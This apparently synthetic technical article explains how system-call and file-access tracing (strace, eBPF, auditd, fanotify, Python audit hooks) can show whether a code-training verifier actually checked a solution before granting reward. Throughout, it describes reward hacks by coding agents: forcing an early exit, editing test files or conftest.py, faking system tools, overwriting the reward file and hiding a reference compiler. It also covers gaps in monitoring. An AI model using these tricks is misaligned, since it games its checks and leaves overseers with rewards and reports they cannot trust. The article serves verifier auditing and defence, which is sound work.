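# System-call and file-access tracing of verifiers during reward computation

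## How a verifier produces a reward, and how a reward can appear without a check

System-call and file-access tracing of verifiers is a way to audit the programs that compute rewards while a language model learns to write code. A verifier checks each of the model's attempts at a task and returns a number, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then makes the behaviour that earned a 1 more frequent. Sometimes a verifier returns a 1 without having done the check. It may never have run the submitted code, never have looked at the code's output, or have run tests that someone had altered. The reward is the same in all these cases, but the verifier makes different system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to start a program or open a file. A tracer such as strace on Linux records these calls in order, and the trace can help show whether the check took place.

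### From a submitted program to a number

The training method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open language models, introduced the term. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second neural network trained on people's preferences scores each answer. RLVR replaces that network with a verification function.

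Some verifiers compare a final answer with a reference, some execute the response, and some are language models that judge it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, divides verifiers this way and adds that all three kinds depend on a trusted answer key or test. Tracing suits the verifiers that execute the response, because running a program and reading its output takes many system calls.

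An episode is one attempt at one task, from the prompt to the reward. On a coding task, the model receives a problem and submits code, called the candidate solution. The code sits in a sandbox, a container or virtual machine that separates it from the rest of the system. The verifier, often in the same sandbox, runs the candidate solution against tests and returns the reward. *Ring-lite* (2025) uses a typical rule, in which the reward is 1 if all test cases pass and 0 otherwise. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a system that injects the checker into the sandbox after the model has finished, runs it and deletes it. This keeps the model from studying the checker, but it also removes the copy that ran, which an investigator would want to see.

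What the trainer does with the number explains why a false 1 matters so much. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, a framework for training coding agents, use a common scheme. For each task the trainer collects a group of attempts with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, and gives each attempt an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + δ)

Here r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If eight attempts all fail and the verifier gives each a 0, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. If the verifier wrongly gives one of them a 1, the mean becomes 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. That attempt then gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the other seven get about −0.38,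 so the entire learning signal for the task comes from the verifier's error.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports experimental evidence on the damage from seven degraded verifiers, each with a fault at exactly one stage of the reward pipeline. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier and separately scored every attempt with an exact one. In every replication run, training against one over-lenient verifier led to lower true reward than training on the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. The rewards came from policy rules compiled into code, not from unit tests, so the effect may differ in size on programming tasks.

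### Processes, files and exit codes

A process is a running program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each process a number and its own memory. When one process starts another, the first is called the parent and the second the child. A child can start its own children, so the processes form a tree.

When a process ends, its parent process receives a small integer called the exit code. By convention, 0 means success and any other value means failure. Many verifiers convert this code into a reward, where 1 is the good outcome. A teaching example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs pytest, a widely used Python test runner, as a child process and returns 1.0 if its exit code is 0. It returns 0.0 for any other code or if the run takes longer than three seconds. But the exit code doesn't show how the process ended. If the tests load the candidate solution into pytest's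 own process, a call to `os._exit(0)` at the start of the solution ends pytest with code 0 before any assertion runs. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) lists this trick among known hacks.

A file's path, such as `tests/test_sort.py`, is a label that leads to an inode, which is the kernel's record of the file's size, owner, permissions and data location on disk. Two paths can lead to the same inode, and one path can lead to a different inode a second later if a process has moved a new file into the old one's place. Knowing which path a program opened is therefore not enough to know which bytes it read.

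To read or write a file, a process first opens its path with a system call, which returns a file descriptor, a small integer such as 3. The process then uses that integer to refer to the file. A child process can inherit open descriptors from its parent, so it can read a file it never opened.

### grade.py and the three facts behind a 1

Take a task that asks for a program to sort a list of numbers. The model submits `solution.py`, and a verifier named `grade.py` checks it. `grade.py` starts pytest on `tests/test_sort.py`. The test starts `solution.py`, which writes its sorted list to `out.txt`, and compares that file with `expected.txt`, the right answer. Pytest writes the result to `report.json`. `grade.py` reads the report and returns 1 if it records a pass, and 0 if not. The process tree looks like this:

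```
grade.py                          reads report.json, returns 1 or 0
└── pytest tests/test_sort.py     reads out.txt and expected.txt,
    │                             writes report.json
    └── solution.py               writes out.txt
```

The grader files are the files the verifier depends on. Here they include `grade.py`, the test, `expected.txt`, any configuration that pytest picks up, pytest itself and the Python interpreter. `solution.py` and `out.txt` come from the model's side. `report.json` is harder to classify because pytest should write it, but in a shared sandbox the candidate solution may be able to write it too.

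A reward of 1 stands for three facts, and these are what a trace should confirm:

1. The verifier executed the solution. Some process in the tree ran `solution.py`.
2. The verifier read the solution's output. The test process opened `out.txt` after `solution.py` had written it, and read it.
3. The verifier loaded the approved test files. `test_sort.py`, `expected.txt` and the other grader files held the same bytes as the versions approved before training.

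If one of these fails and the verifier still produces a reward, the result is a skipped verification, meaning that some or all of the check the reward is supposed to reflect did not happen. `grade.py` can return 1 in each case.

Execution can fail without anyone cheating. Suppose an old `report.json` is still in the directory and pytest crashes on starting. `grade.py` reads a pass in the old file and returns 1. Or suppose pytest skips the test. A carelessly written `grade.py` that counts failures finds none and returns 1. Du and colleagues found a related fault during development. The grader applied the reference patch, which is the known correct fix, so the reward no longer depended on the model's work. They put the incidence at 2.5% before they added defences, though their table of failure modes gives no denominator. Broken environments are common. *Train What You Deploy* marked 6.9% of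 its task instances invalid, most of them because they failed their own test of the starting state. Its pipeline aborts such episodes, but a less careful one would grade them.

A verifier can also run the solution and return a reward without reading the solution's output. For example, if `solution.py` crashes and leaves no `out.txt`, but the test wraps its comparison in an error handler that ignores missing files, the test function still reaches its end, pytest records a pass, and `grade.py` returns 1.

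Candidate code with write access to the test files could copy its own output over `expected.txt`, so that the comparison runs correctly and passes. It could also add a `conftest.py`, a configuration file that pytest loads automatically, and use it to report every test as passed. Du and colleagues give an incidence of 2.4 to 19.4% for agents editing test files, again before defences. An agent can also cheat without changing the tests. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to set up a virtual display with three resolutions, and the verifier called the system tool `xrandr` to list them. In one hack, the agent replaced `xrandr` with a script that printed the three required lines. Tools and interpreters therefore count as grader files.

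*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026), which studies a verifier for evidence records rather than for training, calls this general pattern a "vacuous pass", meaning that the verifier accepts even though the intended comparison was absent, bypassed or never really examined. The paper's diagnosis, that finding no problems is informative only if the detector has been shown to be able to detect one, fits `grade.py` well.

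*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for monitoring agent benchmarks, requires crashes, timeouts and skipped execution to count against the run, a rule known as failing closed. The paper also examines six standard isolation mechanisms. Running the verifier in a separate environment removed most of the exposure to tampering and leaked answers, but none of the six mechanisms reduced the exposure to verifiers that turn a failure into a pass.

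### Why the training record does not settle the matter

A training run normally keeps the prompts, the model's responses, the rewards and the reward curves. For the sorting task, the entry contains the text of `solution.py` and the number 1, and every failure just described can leave the same entry. A rising curve doesn't rule out these failures either, because it measures how well the model optimises the verifier pipeline and not necessarily progress on the task, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes about its own results.

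Zheng and colleagues point out that even full transcripts of an agent's actions omit what happens on the host, such as how the system assembled the inputs to scoring and where it collected the reward from. Their monitor, which uses infrastructure records of these events, was 96% accurate at distinguishing runs that exploited a flaw from runs that were only exposed to one, compared with 36% for a detector that had only transcripts. These figures come from benchmark runs, and the monitor tracks larger events, such as when a file is handed to the verifier, rather than individual system calls.

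Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a more general result in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Let R(x, y) be the verifier's verdict on response y to prompt x, with 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, and let c(x, y) be 1 if the response is correct and 0 if not. An accepted error is a response with R = 1 and c = 0. They define the training record as all prompts, sampled responses and verifier verdicts so far, the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients, and anything that can be computed from these. The definition is this broad so that poor logging cannot explain the result.

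The proof compares two possible worlds, one in which every accepted response is correct and one in which some are not. The same training run starts in both, with the same random choices. At each step, the model samples the same response, the verifier (which has no access to c) returns the same verdict, and the trainer makes the same update, so by induction the two records are identical. A monitor that reads only the record must then raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither, so it is wrong in one of them.

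Identifying which responses are correct is no easier. Take any assignment c₁ of correctness that makes some accepted responses right and some wrong, and swap the labels on all of them: c₂ = R − c₁. The record is the same under both assignments, so the monitor makes the same prediction about a given accepted response, and that prediction is wrong under exactly one of them. The monitor's error probabilities under the two assignments therefore add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more. Knowing that errors exist does not help, because both assignments contain some. Moya and colleagues also show that no automatic correction based on the record alone is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without losing correct responses.

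The theorem assumes a fixed verifier with a yes-or-no verdict, a fixed distribution of prompts, a verifier that never rejects a correct response, and no information about correctness apart from the verdicts. Real verifiers do reject correct work, but dropping that assumption only enlarges the set of possible worlds, so the impossibility result still holds. The last assumption matters most. The argument doesn't apply to anyone who knows enough about the task to exclude one of the two worlds, and a monitor may well succeed on a particular task. The theorem rules out a guarantee that it will succeed on all of them. The paper also includes a small demonstration in which a language model had to replace a sequence of digits and the verifier checked only the last two. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses on test prompts, and 2.2% were correct.

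### What a trace adds, and what it leaves open

That record does not include a trace, but adding one would not by itself lift the limit. The system calls depend on the response, the verifier and the files in the sandbox, not on the hidden label c, so the same induction would still hold with the trace included.

The trace shows whether the verdict came from the check. If the trace is complete and contains no process for `solution.py`, the reward of 1 did not come from running the submitted program, although that program may still sort correctly. If the trace confirms all three facts, the 1 is the result of running the approved tests on the submitted code. Concluding that the code is correct also requires evidence from elsewhere that the tests are good. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), a benchmark of evaluation tampering, similarly combines several kinds of evidence. It logs file accesses, hashes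 the evaluation code and compares the reported score with a trusted one, and treats no single signal as sufficient.

Tests often accept incorrect code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used language models to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. On 22.4% of the tasks, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix, and the figure rose to 57.8% with a stronger attacking model. One such patch changed its behaviour only when it found particular test functions on the call stack. The verifier ran the code against the right tests, so a trace of that episode could show nothing wrong.

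Zhong and colleagues count the display task among 323 tasks, out of 1,968, that agents could pass without solving, and they found three independent hacks for it. One replaced a real program with a fake one and another overwrote test files. A trace combined with hashes of the grader files could expose both. The third hard-coded the expected output, which left every grader file unchanged, so the hashes would not reveal it.

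## How strace, eBPF and auditd record what a verifier does

A process's memory is separate from the kernel's, so the process gets all its information about a file from the results of system calls. *strace(1)* (2026), the manual page for strace, notes that this separation sometimes makes it possible to deduce what a process did from the inputs and outputs of its system calls. In the sorting example, if no call brought the contents of `out.txt` into the pytest process, directly or through another process, pytest did not compare the solution's output with anything.

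strace, eBPF and auditd all record these calls, but from different places. strace is an ordinary program that stops the verifier at each call and inspects it from outside. eBPF programs run inside the kernel. auditd receives its records from an auditing system built into the kernel. The choice affects how much the tracing slows the verifier, what each record contains, and whether the tool can refuse a call as well as record it.

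### strace and the ptrace interface

strace relies on ptrace, a system call that lets one process (the tracer) stop another (the tracee) and read or change its memory and registers. Debuggers rely on it too. *ptrace(2)*, the manual page for this call, describes the cycle that a tracer goes through for every system call. With `strace python3 grade.py` it runs as follows:

1. strace creates a child process and attaches to it. The child calls `execve`, which replaces the program it is running with `python3 grade.py`.
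2. strace lets the child run. When the child makes a system call, the kernel stops it just before carrying out the call and notifies strace.
3. strace reads the number of the call and its arguments, of which there are at most six. For a file name, the argument is only the address of the text, so strace copies the text from the child's memory.
4. strace restarts the child. The kernel carries out the call and stops the child a second time when the call finishes.
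5. strace reads the return value, writes a line to the trace and restarts the child.

Each line of strace output gives the name of the call, its arguments in brackets and its return value. If pytest opens `out.txt`, the line might be `openat(AT_FDCWD, "out.txt", O_RDONLY) = 5`. The 5 is the new file descriptor, and `AT_FDCWD` means the path starts from the current directory. If the file doesn't exist, the line ends in `= -1 ENOENT (No such file or directory)`. strace stops the process twice per call, which makes it run more slowly.

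By default, strace follows only the process it started. A trace of `grade.py` made this way contains no process for `solution.py`, so an analyst who assumes the trace is complete would raise a false alarm about an honest run. With the option `-f`, the kernel automatically attaches strace to every child that a traced process creates. Each child starts out stopped, so strace records its calls from the first one. The exception is a child created with the flag `CLONE_UNTRACED`, which strace doesn't follow. The parent's call still appears in the trace, so an analyst can search for the flag.

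When the traced command ends, strace exits with the same exit code. A trainer that converts the exit code into a reward can therefore put strace in front of the verifier without changing anything else. But strace can change how some verifiers behave. Programs such as `sudo`, which normally run with the privileges of the file's owner, lose those privileges under strace unless root starts strace and names the user with `-u`. A verifier that uses `sudo` to run the candidate solution under a weaker account could fail for this reason alone. A thread can have only one tracer at a time, so a task that asks the model to use a debugger may break.

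### Stopping only on selected calls

Most of a verifier's system calls are irrelevant to the reward. A Python process constantly allocates memory and looks up file details, and plain strace pauses the process for every call, including those the user asked strace not to print.

The option `--seccomp-bpf` moves the selection into the kernel. Seccomp is a kernel feature that runs a short filter program each time a process makes a system call. The filter can let the call through, refuse it, kill the process or notify a tracer. strace installs a filter that notifies it of the selected calls and lets the rest through without stopping the process. A selected call still stops the process twice, once when the filter triggers and once when the call returns.

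According to *strace(1)*, the option works only together with `-f`, and not on processes that were already running when strace attached to them. If the filter can't be set up, strace stops on every call instead, which is slower but loses nothing. If the sandbox has its own seccomp filter and that filter refuses a call or kills the process, strace may not be notified that the process made the call. This is tolerable for establishing the three facts behind a reward, because a refused call didn't read or change any file. But an investigator who wants to know whether the candidate solution *tried* to change the tests would lose the evidence.

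strace can also interfere with calls on purpose. Its option `--inject` makes chosen calls return an error, or return a false success, without carrying them out. This is a handy way to test a verifier before training. Combined with a filter on the path `out.txt`, it can make every attempt to open that file fail. If `grade.py` still returns 1, its reward doesn't depend on the solution's output.

### eBPF: recording inside the kernel

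An eBPF program runs in the kernel and records each call as it happens. The kernel doesn't have to stop the process and wake a tracer each time, as it does with strace, so eBPF is a better candidate for tracing many verifiers at once.

An engineer writes a small program, usually in a restricted form of C, compiles it and loads it with the `bpf` system call. The kernel first checks that the program will finish and that it accesses only permitted memory. Kernel developers call this checking component the "verifier", but it has nothing to do with the verifiers that compute rewards. The engineer then attaches the program to a hook, a place in the kernel where it should run. Three kinds of hook matter here:

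- Tracepoints are fixed positions that kernel developers have marked for this purpose. Every common system call has one at its entry and one at its exit.
- Kprobes attach to almost any function in the kernel. They reach details that tracepoints leave out, but a kernel update may rename or remove the function.
- Security-module hooks sit where the kernel asks whether it should allow an operation, such as opening a file or starting a program.

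When pytest opens `out.txt`, an eBPF program at the entry tracepoint copies the path into a table in kernel memory, keyed by thread ID. When the call ends, a program at the exit tracepoint looks up the path by the same ID, adds the return value and sends off the record. The path in this record is only the text that the process supplied. A program on the security-module hook for opening files receives the kernel's own structure for the file, which includes its inode. But this hook runs before the open has finished, so the program can't know whether the open succeeded. Combining the hook with the exit tracepoint gives a verifier tracer the fullest record.

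Only security-module hooks are meant for blocking operations. The Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020) gives an example of a program attached to the hook for changes to memory permissions. The program either writes an audit record or returns the error `-EPERM`, which makes the kernel refuse the change. The same approach could stop every process from opening `expected.txt` for writing while `grade.py` runs.

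### Choosing which processes to record

A busy machine may run hundreds of sandboxes, and an eBPF program on a system-call tracepoint runs whenever a process in any of them makes that call, so it first checks whether the call came from a process of interest.

The tracer can follow the process tree. It puts the process ID of `grade.py` into a table. Another small program adds each child created by a process in the table and removes each process that exits. This adds pytest and `solution.py` without anyone having to specify their names.

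The other way is to filter by control group. Linux uses control groups to limit memory and processor time for a set of processes, and container software normally gives each container its own group. The eBPF program compares the current process's group number with the target group's number.

The two filters can record different events from the same episode. Suppose the model left a background process running in the sandbox before grading began, and this process overwrites `expected.txt` while pytest is starting. A filter on the sandbox's control group records the write, but a filter on the process tree misses it because the process isn't a descendant of `grade.py`. If `grade.py` runs outside the sandbox, though, the control-group filter misses the verifier, so the tracer needs both filters.

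Security-module programs can also attach directly to one control group. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* warns that returning 0 then denies the operation, whereas it allows the operation when the program is attached to the whole system. If an engineer moved a recording program from the whole system to a control group without changing its return value, it would block the verifier's file accesses.

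### From the kernel to the trace file

Because the eBPF program can't write a log file itself, it puts its records into a ring buffer, a block of memory that is reused from the beginning once the end is reached. An ordinary program outside the kernel then reads the records and stores them. The older design had a separate buffer for each processor core. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF ring buffer* gives two reasons for the newer shared buffer: it makes better use of memory, and it keeps events in order when they happen one after another on different cores.

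The second of the three facts, that the test read `out.txt` after `solution.py` had written it, depends on the order of events. The two processes may well run on different cores. If each core has its own buffer, the program that collects the records could receive the read before the write and would have to sort them itself.

The shared buffer delivers records to the reader in the order in which eBPF programs reserved space for them. A lock ensures that only one program reserves space at a time. The program then fills in its record and commits it. A record that is ready early waits until all earlier ones are complete. If the buffer has no room, the reservation fails immediately and the verifier keeps running, which leaves a gap in the trace that goes unnoticed unless the tracer counts such failures.

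Paths vary in length, but a program can reserve only a fixed amount of space. It must either reserve enough for the longest path it accepts or use a different function that takes records of any length but makes an extra copy.

### auditd and its rules

The Linux audit system grew out of security monitoring, where administrators want a lasting record of who opened a sensitive file. It has a part in the kernel, which compares system calls with a list of rules, and a background program, auditd, which collects the resulting records and writes them to a log. Two rules for the sorting task might look like this:

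```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F path=/work/expected.txt -F perm=wa -F key=grader
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve,execveat -F uid=1500 -F key=verifier-exec
```

The first rule logs an event whenever a process opens `expected.txt` for writing or changes its attributes. The second logs every program that user 1500 starts, on the assumption that this account runs only verifiers. The `key` labels the records so that they are easy to find later.

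According to *auditctl(8)*, the manual page for the program that loads such rules, the kernel fills in an audit record when a matching call begins and writes it out when the call ends, so the record includes the result. The record then waits in a queue, which holds 64 entries by default, until auditd collects it. When the queue overflows, the kernel discards records and counts them. A typical record of an open call also contains the process ID, the parent's process ID, the path and the inode number.

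File rules in auditd leave out `read` and `write` calls because those would swamp the log. The kernel instead checks the flags with which a process opens the file, so a record with the permission `r` shows that pytest opened `out.txt` for reading, but not that it read any data. Recording the reads requires a separate rule for the `read` call, which then records reads from every file and connection within its scope.

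The rules are also hard to limit to one verifier. They can select calls by user, process number, parent process or program, but the fields in *auditctl(8)* don't include control groups or whole process trees. A rule also can't match the text of an argument, because the kernel receives only the text's address. The first rule above therefore uses `path`, which the kernel tracks by inode, instead of looking for `openat` calls that mention `expected.txt`.

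Grubb (2023), in *audit.rules(7)*, describes further traps in writing the rules:

- The kernel evaluates system-call rules for every program on the machine, so rules meant for verifiers also slow down everything else that runs there.
- A rule on a directory covers its subdirectories but stops at a mount point, where another file system is attached. Sandboxes often mount the tests separately, and a rule on the parent directory would then miss them.
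- Rules marked `arch=b64` cover only 64-bit calls. A 32-bit program needs a second set.
- Programs can hand file operations to the kernel in batches through an interface called io_uring. The audit system has a separate list of rules for these operations.

When an audit rule produces no records, Grubb suggests using strace to see which calls the program actually makes. It is also sensible to build a verifier's rules this way, by tracing a few honest runs with strace and then writing audit rules for the calls that appear.

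### fanotify and Python's audit hooks

fanotify is a kernel interface for following what happens to files. Virus scanners use it. A listening program marks the files, directories or whole file systems it cares about, and the kernel sends it an event when a process opens, reads, changes or executes one of them. *fanotify(7)*, its manual page, explains that an event normally contains the number of the process and an open descriptor for the file itself.

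For some kinds of event, fanotify makes the process wait until the listener grants or refuses access. When pytest tries to open `test_sort.py`, the listener could use the descriptor fanotify supplies to read the file, compute its digest, and let pytest continue only if the digest matches the approved one. This would check the file that pytest is about to open, rather than whatever the path led to a moment earlier.

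fanotify is weaker as a record of the whole run. It doesn't report how processes are related, and the kernel may merge consecutive events on one file by the same process into a single event, though it never merges two requests for permission. A process may also have ended by the time the listener reads the event, in which case its number is of little help in finding out what it was.

Python has had its own audit hooks since version 3.8. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), the design document, proposed them to make the Python runtime's actions visible to auditing tools, which can also limit those actions. A hook is a function that Python calls before certain events, such as importing a module, opening a file or starting another program. It can stop the action by raising an error. Hooks can add detail to a system-call trace. If the trace shows that pytest opened `conftest.py`, a hook can show that Python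 was importing it as a module.

Python's audit hooks run inside the traced process. If the tests import the candidate solution into pytest's own process, the solution shares memory with the hook and may be able to disable it or change what it reports. Compiled code can also open files without going through Python, which triggers no hook. Heimes (2019) conceded in *PEP 578*, a message in the developers' discussion of the proposal, that they could not provide a fully secure hook for native code. Dower and Heimes (2019) called the hooks "one piece of a complete security solution" in a conference talk, *Auditing Hooks and Security Transparency for Python*. For verifiers, the hooks work best as a supplement to a tracer that runs outside the traced process.

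### An honest run of grade.py

The following trace is an invented example in the format of strace with `-f`, which includes child processes, and `-y`, which adds the path to each file descriptor. It shortens some arguments and omits many lines, such as those for loading Python's libraries. The first column is a line number for reference, the second is the process number, and the notes on the right give the fact each line supports.

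```
 1  4101 execve("/usr/bin/python3", ["python3", "grade.py"], ...) = 0
 2  4101 clone(...) = 4102
 3  4102 execve("/usr/bin/pytest", ["pytest", "tests/test_sort.py"], ...) = 0
 4  4102 openat(..., "tests/test_sort.py", O_RDONLY) = 3                  fact 3
 5  4102 clone(...) = 4103                                               fact 1
 6  4103 execve("/usr/bin/python3", ["python3", "solution.py"], ...) = 0  fact 1
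 7  4103 openat(..., "solution.py", O_RDONLY) = 3                         fact 1
 8  4103 write(4</work/out.txt>, "1 2 3 5 8\n", 10) = 10                  fact 2
 9  4103 exit_group(0) = ?                                               fact 1
10  4102 openat(..., "out.txt", O_RDONLY) = 5                             fact 2
11  4102 read(5</work/out.txt>, "1 2 3 5 8\n", 4096) = 10                 fact 2
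12  4102 openat(..., "expected.txt", O_RDONLY) = 6                        fact 3
13  4102 write(7</work/report.json>, "{\"passed\": 1, ...}", 26) = 26
14  4101 read(3</work/report.json>, "{\"passed\": 1, ...}", 4096) = 26
15  4101 write(1<pipe:[88213]>, "1\n", 2) = 2
```

Fact 1 is that the verifier executed the solution. The `clone` calls in lines 2 and 5 create new processes and return their process IDs, which link `grade.py` (4101) to pytest (4102) and pytest to the solution (4103). Line 6 starts Python with `solution.py` as an argument, but this alone doesn't show that Python opened the file. Line 7 shows Python opening it. Line 9 ends the process with exit code 0, and the trace shows a question mark in place of a return value because the call does not return.

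Fact 2 is that the verifier read the solution's output. The solution writes 10 bytes to `out.txt` in line 8, and pytest opens the file in line 10 and reads 10 bytes in line 11. The process numbers show which process made each call, and the order shows that pytest read the file after the solution wrote to it. Pytest then compares the output with the right answer in memory, without a system call, so the comparison doesn't appear in the trace.

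The trace only partly supports fact 3, that the verifier loaded the approved test files. Lines 4 and 12 show that pytest opened files with the right names, but the files' digests are needed to confirm that they held the approved bytes.

The last three lines connect the check to the reward. Pytest writes the report, then `grade.py` reads it and sends a 1 to the trainer through a pipe. If pytest had crashed and `grade.py` had read an old `report.json`, line 13 would be missing, but lines 14 and 15 would look the same.

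### The smallest useful record

The example needs only six calls: `clone`, `execve`, `exit_group`, `openat`, `read` and `write`. They are the smallest set that can provide evidence about all three facts, but real programs use variants of them. A process can start a child with `fork`, `vfork` or `clone3`, and read a file with `pread64` or `readv`. It can also map a file into its memory with `mmap` and then read the contents without further calls. A usable tracer has to include these, as well as `rename` and the other calls that change which file a path leads to. A verifier often kills a solution that takes too long, and a killed process never calls `exit_group`, so the tracer must record deaths by signal separately, as strace does.

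A reasonable strace command for `grade.py` would be:

```
strace -f -y -s 256 --seccomp-bpf -o /trace/grade.txt \
  -e trace=%process,%file,read,pread64,readv,write,pwrite64,writev,mmap \
  python3 grade.py
```

Here `%process` selects the calls that create, start and end processes, and `%file` selects all calls that take a file name. `read` and `write` take a file descriptor instead, so the command has to list them separately. `-s 256` makes strace print up to 256 bytes of each string instead of the default 32. strace always prints file names in full, but the default limit would cut short a long path in a program's arguments.

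It is tempting to save space by keeping only a list of paths. That discards most of what makes the trace useful.

A trace needs return values to show whether a file access succeeded. If `solution.py` crashes without writing `out.txt` and the test ignores the missing file, pytest still tries to open it, so the path appears in the trace just as it would after an honest run. The return value `-1 ENOENT` shows that the file was missing. Return values also give the descriptor and process numbers that link one line to the next, and the number of bytes a process read. strace's `-z` option is a poor compromise because it keeps only successful calls, which removes the failed open, and it may also print calls out of order.

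If another process replaces `out.txt` with a different file before pytest reads it, the path in the trace stays the same. The inode number, together with the number of the device that holds the file, distinguishes the two files. strace's `-y` option prints paths but not inodes. The `-v` option shows inodes in the output of calls that retrieve a file's details, such as `fstat`, and Python normally makes such a call after opening a file. The inode doesn't identify the file's contents, because a process can overwrite them without changing the inode.

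Without process IDs, a trace can't show whether the verifier read a solution's output or the solution read back its own output to check it. In a container, a process can have one ID inside and another outside. strace can print both, which helps match the trace with the verifier's own log. Linux also reuses IDs after processes end, so identifying the process an ID referred to at a given time requires records of process creation and exit.

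The tools differ in how easily they supply these details:

| Tool | Where it runs | What it records | Can it also block? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strace | A separate process, attached through ptrace | Selected or all system calls, with arguments, return values and process numbers | Yes, by making calls fail, though mainly for testing | Examining one verifier closely, or deciding what other tools should record |
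| eBPF on tracepoints or kprobes | In the kernel, with a reader outside it | Whatever the engineer programs, including return values and inodes | Not in ordinary use | Continuous tracing of many sandboxes from the host |
| eBPF on security-module hooks | In the kernel, with a reader outside it | Attempts to open, execute or change files, with the kernel's own file data | Yes | Protecting grader files while recording access to them |
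| auditd | Rules in the kernel, with a background program that writes the log | Calls that match a rule, with results, process numbers and inodes, but not reads under file rules | No | A lasting record of access to a few important files |
| fanotify | Events from the kernel to a listening program | Opens, reads, changes and executions of marked files, with a process number and usually a descriptor | Yes, for permission events | Checking a grader file's digest as the verifier opens it |
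| Python audit hooks | Inside the traced Python process | Python events such as imports, file opens and program starts | Yes, by raising an error | Explaining why Python opened a file, alongside a tracer outside the process |

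## Evidence that the candidate solution was executed

A reward of 1 depends first on the verifier having run the submitted program. `solution.py` can appear in a trace for several reasons, and most of them fall short of that. Four words need a fixed meaning:

- The solution is *present* if the file exists in the sandbox. The trace may show the call that created it, or nothing at all.
- It is *opened* if some process has obtained a file descriptor for it. A program that copies, searches or hashes the file also opens it.
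- It is *imported* if a Python process has loaded it as a module. Python then runs the file's top-level statements, but in a file made up of functions those statements only define the functions.
- It is *executed* if, during the episode and on the verifier's behalf, a process has run the submitted code on the test's input and ended in a way the test expects.

A system-call trace can confirm only part of the last definition, because a function call happens in a process's memory and needs no system call. The trace can show that a process loaded the code and how the process ended, but an analyst has to infer that the code performed its task in between.

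### Compiled and interpreted programs

For a compiled program, the evidence is a successful `execve` of a file with the same digest as the submitted one. If the model submits source code, the digest should match the program the verifier builds from it. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark whose verifiers always rebuild the program from the agent's source code and ignore any binary the agent left behind. A trace that covers the build can connect the source file the compiler read to the program the kernel later started. A compiled library has no `execve` of its own because the test program maps it into memory, so its trace resembles that of an import.

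Even an `execve` of the right file doesn't show that the file produced the output itself. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own verifiers during development. One task was to write a compiler for Protocol Buffers, a data exchange format. The attacking submission passed with a small C program that ran the official compiler, which was hidden in the submission as a compressed file and unpacked during the build. A trace would have contained the expected `execve`, followed by a second one in which the submitted program started the official compiler. The benchmark now scans for such copies and monitors graded programs for hand-offs to other processes. A tracer can also detect hand-offs if it has a list of the programs that a solution may start, which is empty for many tasks.

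For an interpreted program, `execve` identifies the interpreter, which is the same file for every solution, so the evidence has to come from the interpreter opening and reading the submitted source. When a test in `grade.py` starts `python3 solution.py`, Python runs the script from the top, so a read followed by a normal exit is fairly good evidence that the solution was executed. If a test imports the solution instead, the read shows only that Python loaded the file, and the test may not have called any of its functions.

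### A rule for the trace

The test for execution has three parts, which must occur in this order within one episode:

1. A descendant of the verifier loads the submitted file. It either executes the file directly or is an interpreter that opens and reads it.
2. That process ends as the test expects.
3. The test process then writes the report.

Written as times, the rule is:

t(start) < t(load) < t(exit) < t(report) < t(reward)

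If pytest imports the solution into its own process, that process has to load the solution, write the report, and then exit, so the exit code to check is pytest's.

The traced execution must come from a descendant of the verifier process, because a coding agent usually runs its own program many times while it works. Those runs happen in the same sandbox and may look identical to the verifier's, but they are not evidence that the verifier ran anything.

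The expected exit code is sometimes nonzero. The verifier that Zeng and colleagues built for a Lua interpreter includes programs that must stop with an error. Without them, an interpreter whose `assert` never fails could pass by running every program to completion. The rule therefore needs the expected exit code for each test. A process that the verifier killed at the time limit normally fails the second part of the rule.

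The third part specifies which process must write the report because other processes may also write it. In another attack on *Multi-step SWE*, a background process overwrote the reward file with a 1. A trace of the whole sandbox would show that this write came from outside the verifier's process tree.

The honest run of `grade.py` traced earlier satisfies the rule. The load appears in lines 6 and 7, the exit in line 9 and the report in line 13. When `grade.py` relies on an old report, the trace contains neither the load nor the writing of a report. When `solution.py` crashes with an uncaught error and the test ignores the missing output, Python exits with code 1, so the run fails the second part of the rule even though pytest reports a pass.

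An exit code of 0 is limited evidence of execution, because a program can fail and still return it. *RSE of a Quantum Transport Code and its Effects* (2026), an account of improving a scientific program, describes a test that tried to open a file that didn't exist, printed an error message and exited with code 0. The developers discovered the problem as soon as they made the program return an error code on serious errors. A rule that accepts exit code 0 would have passed this test, although a system-call trace would have recorded the failed open.

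### Early exits and skipped tests in training

Exit codes work well when nobody is trying to manipulate them. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which builds training tasks from software repositories, grades by the exit code of the test command. Its researchers ran the tests before and after applying the correct fix, and compared the exit codes with labels they had assigned by reading the test reports. The two agreed in all 765 cases in the environments built with GPT-4.1-mini. But these runs included no code from a model being trained to earn the reward.

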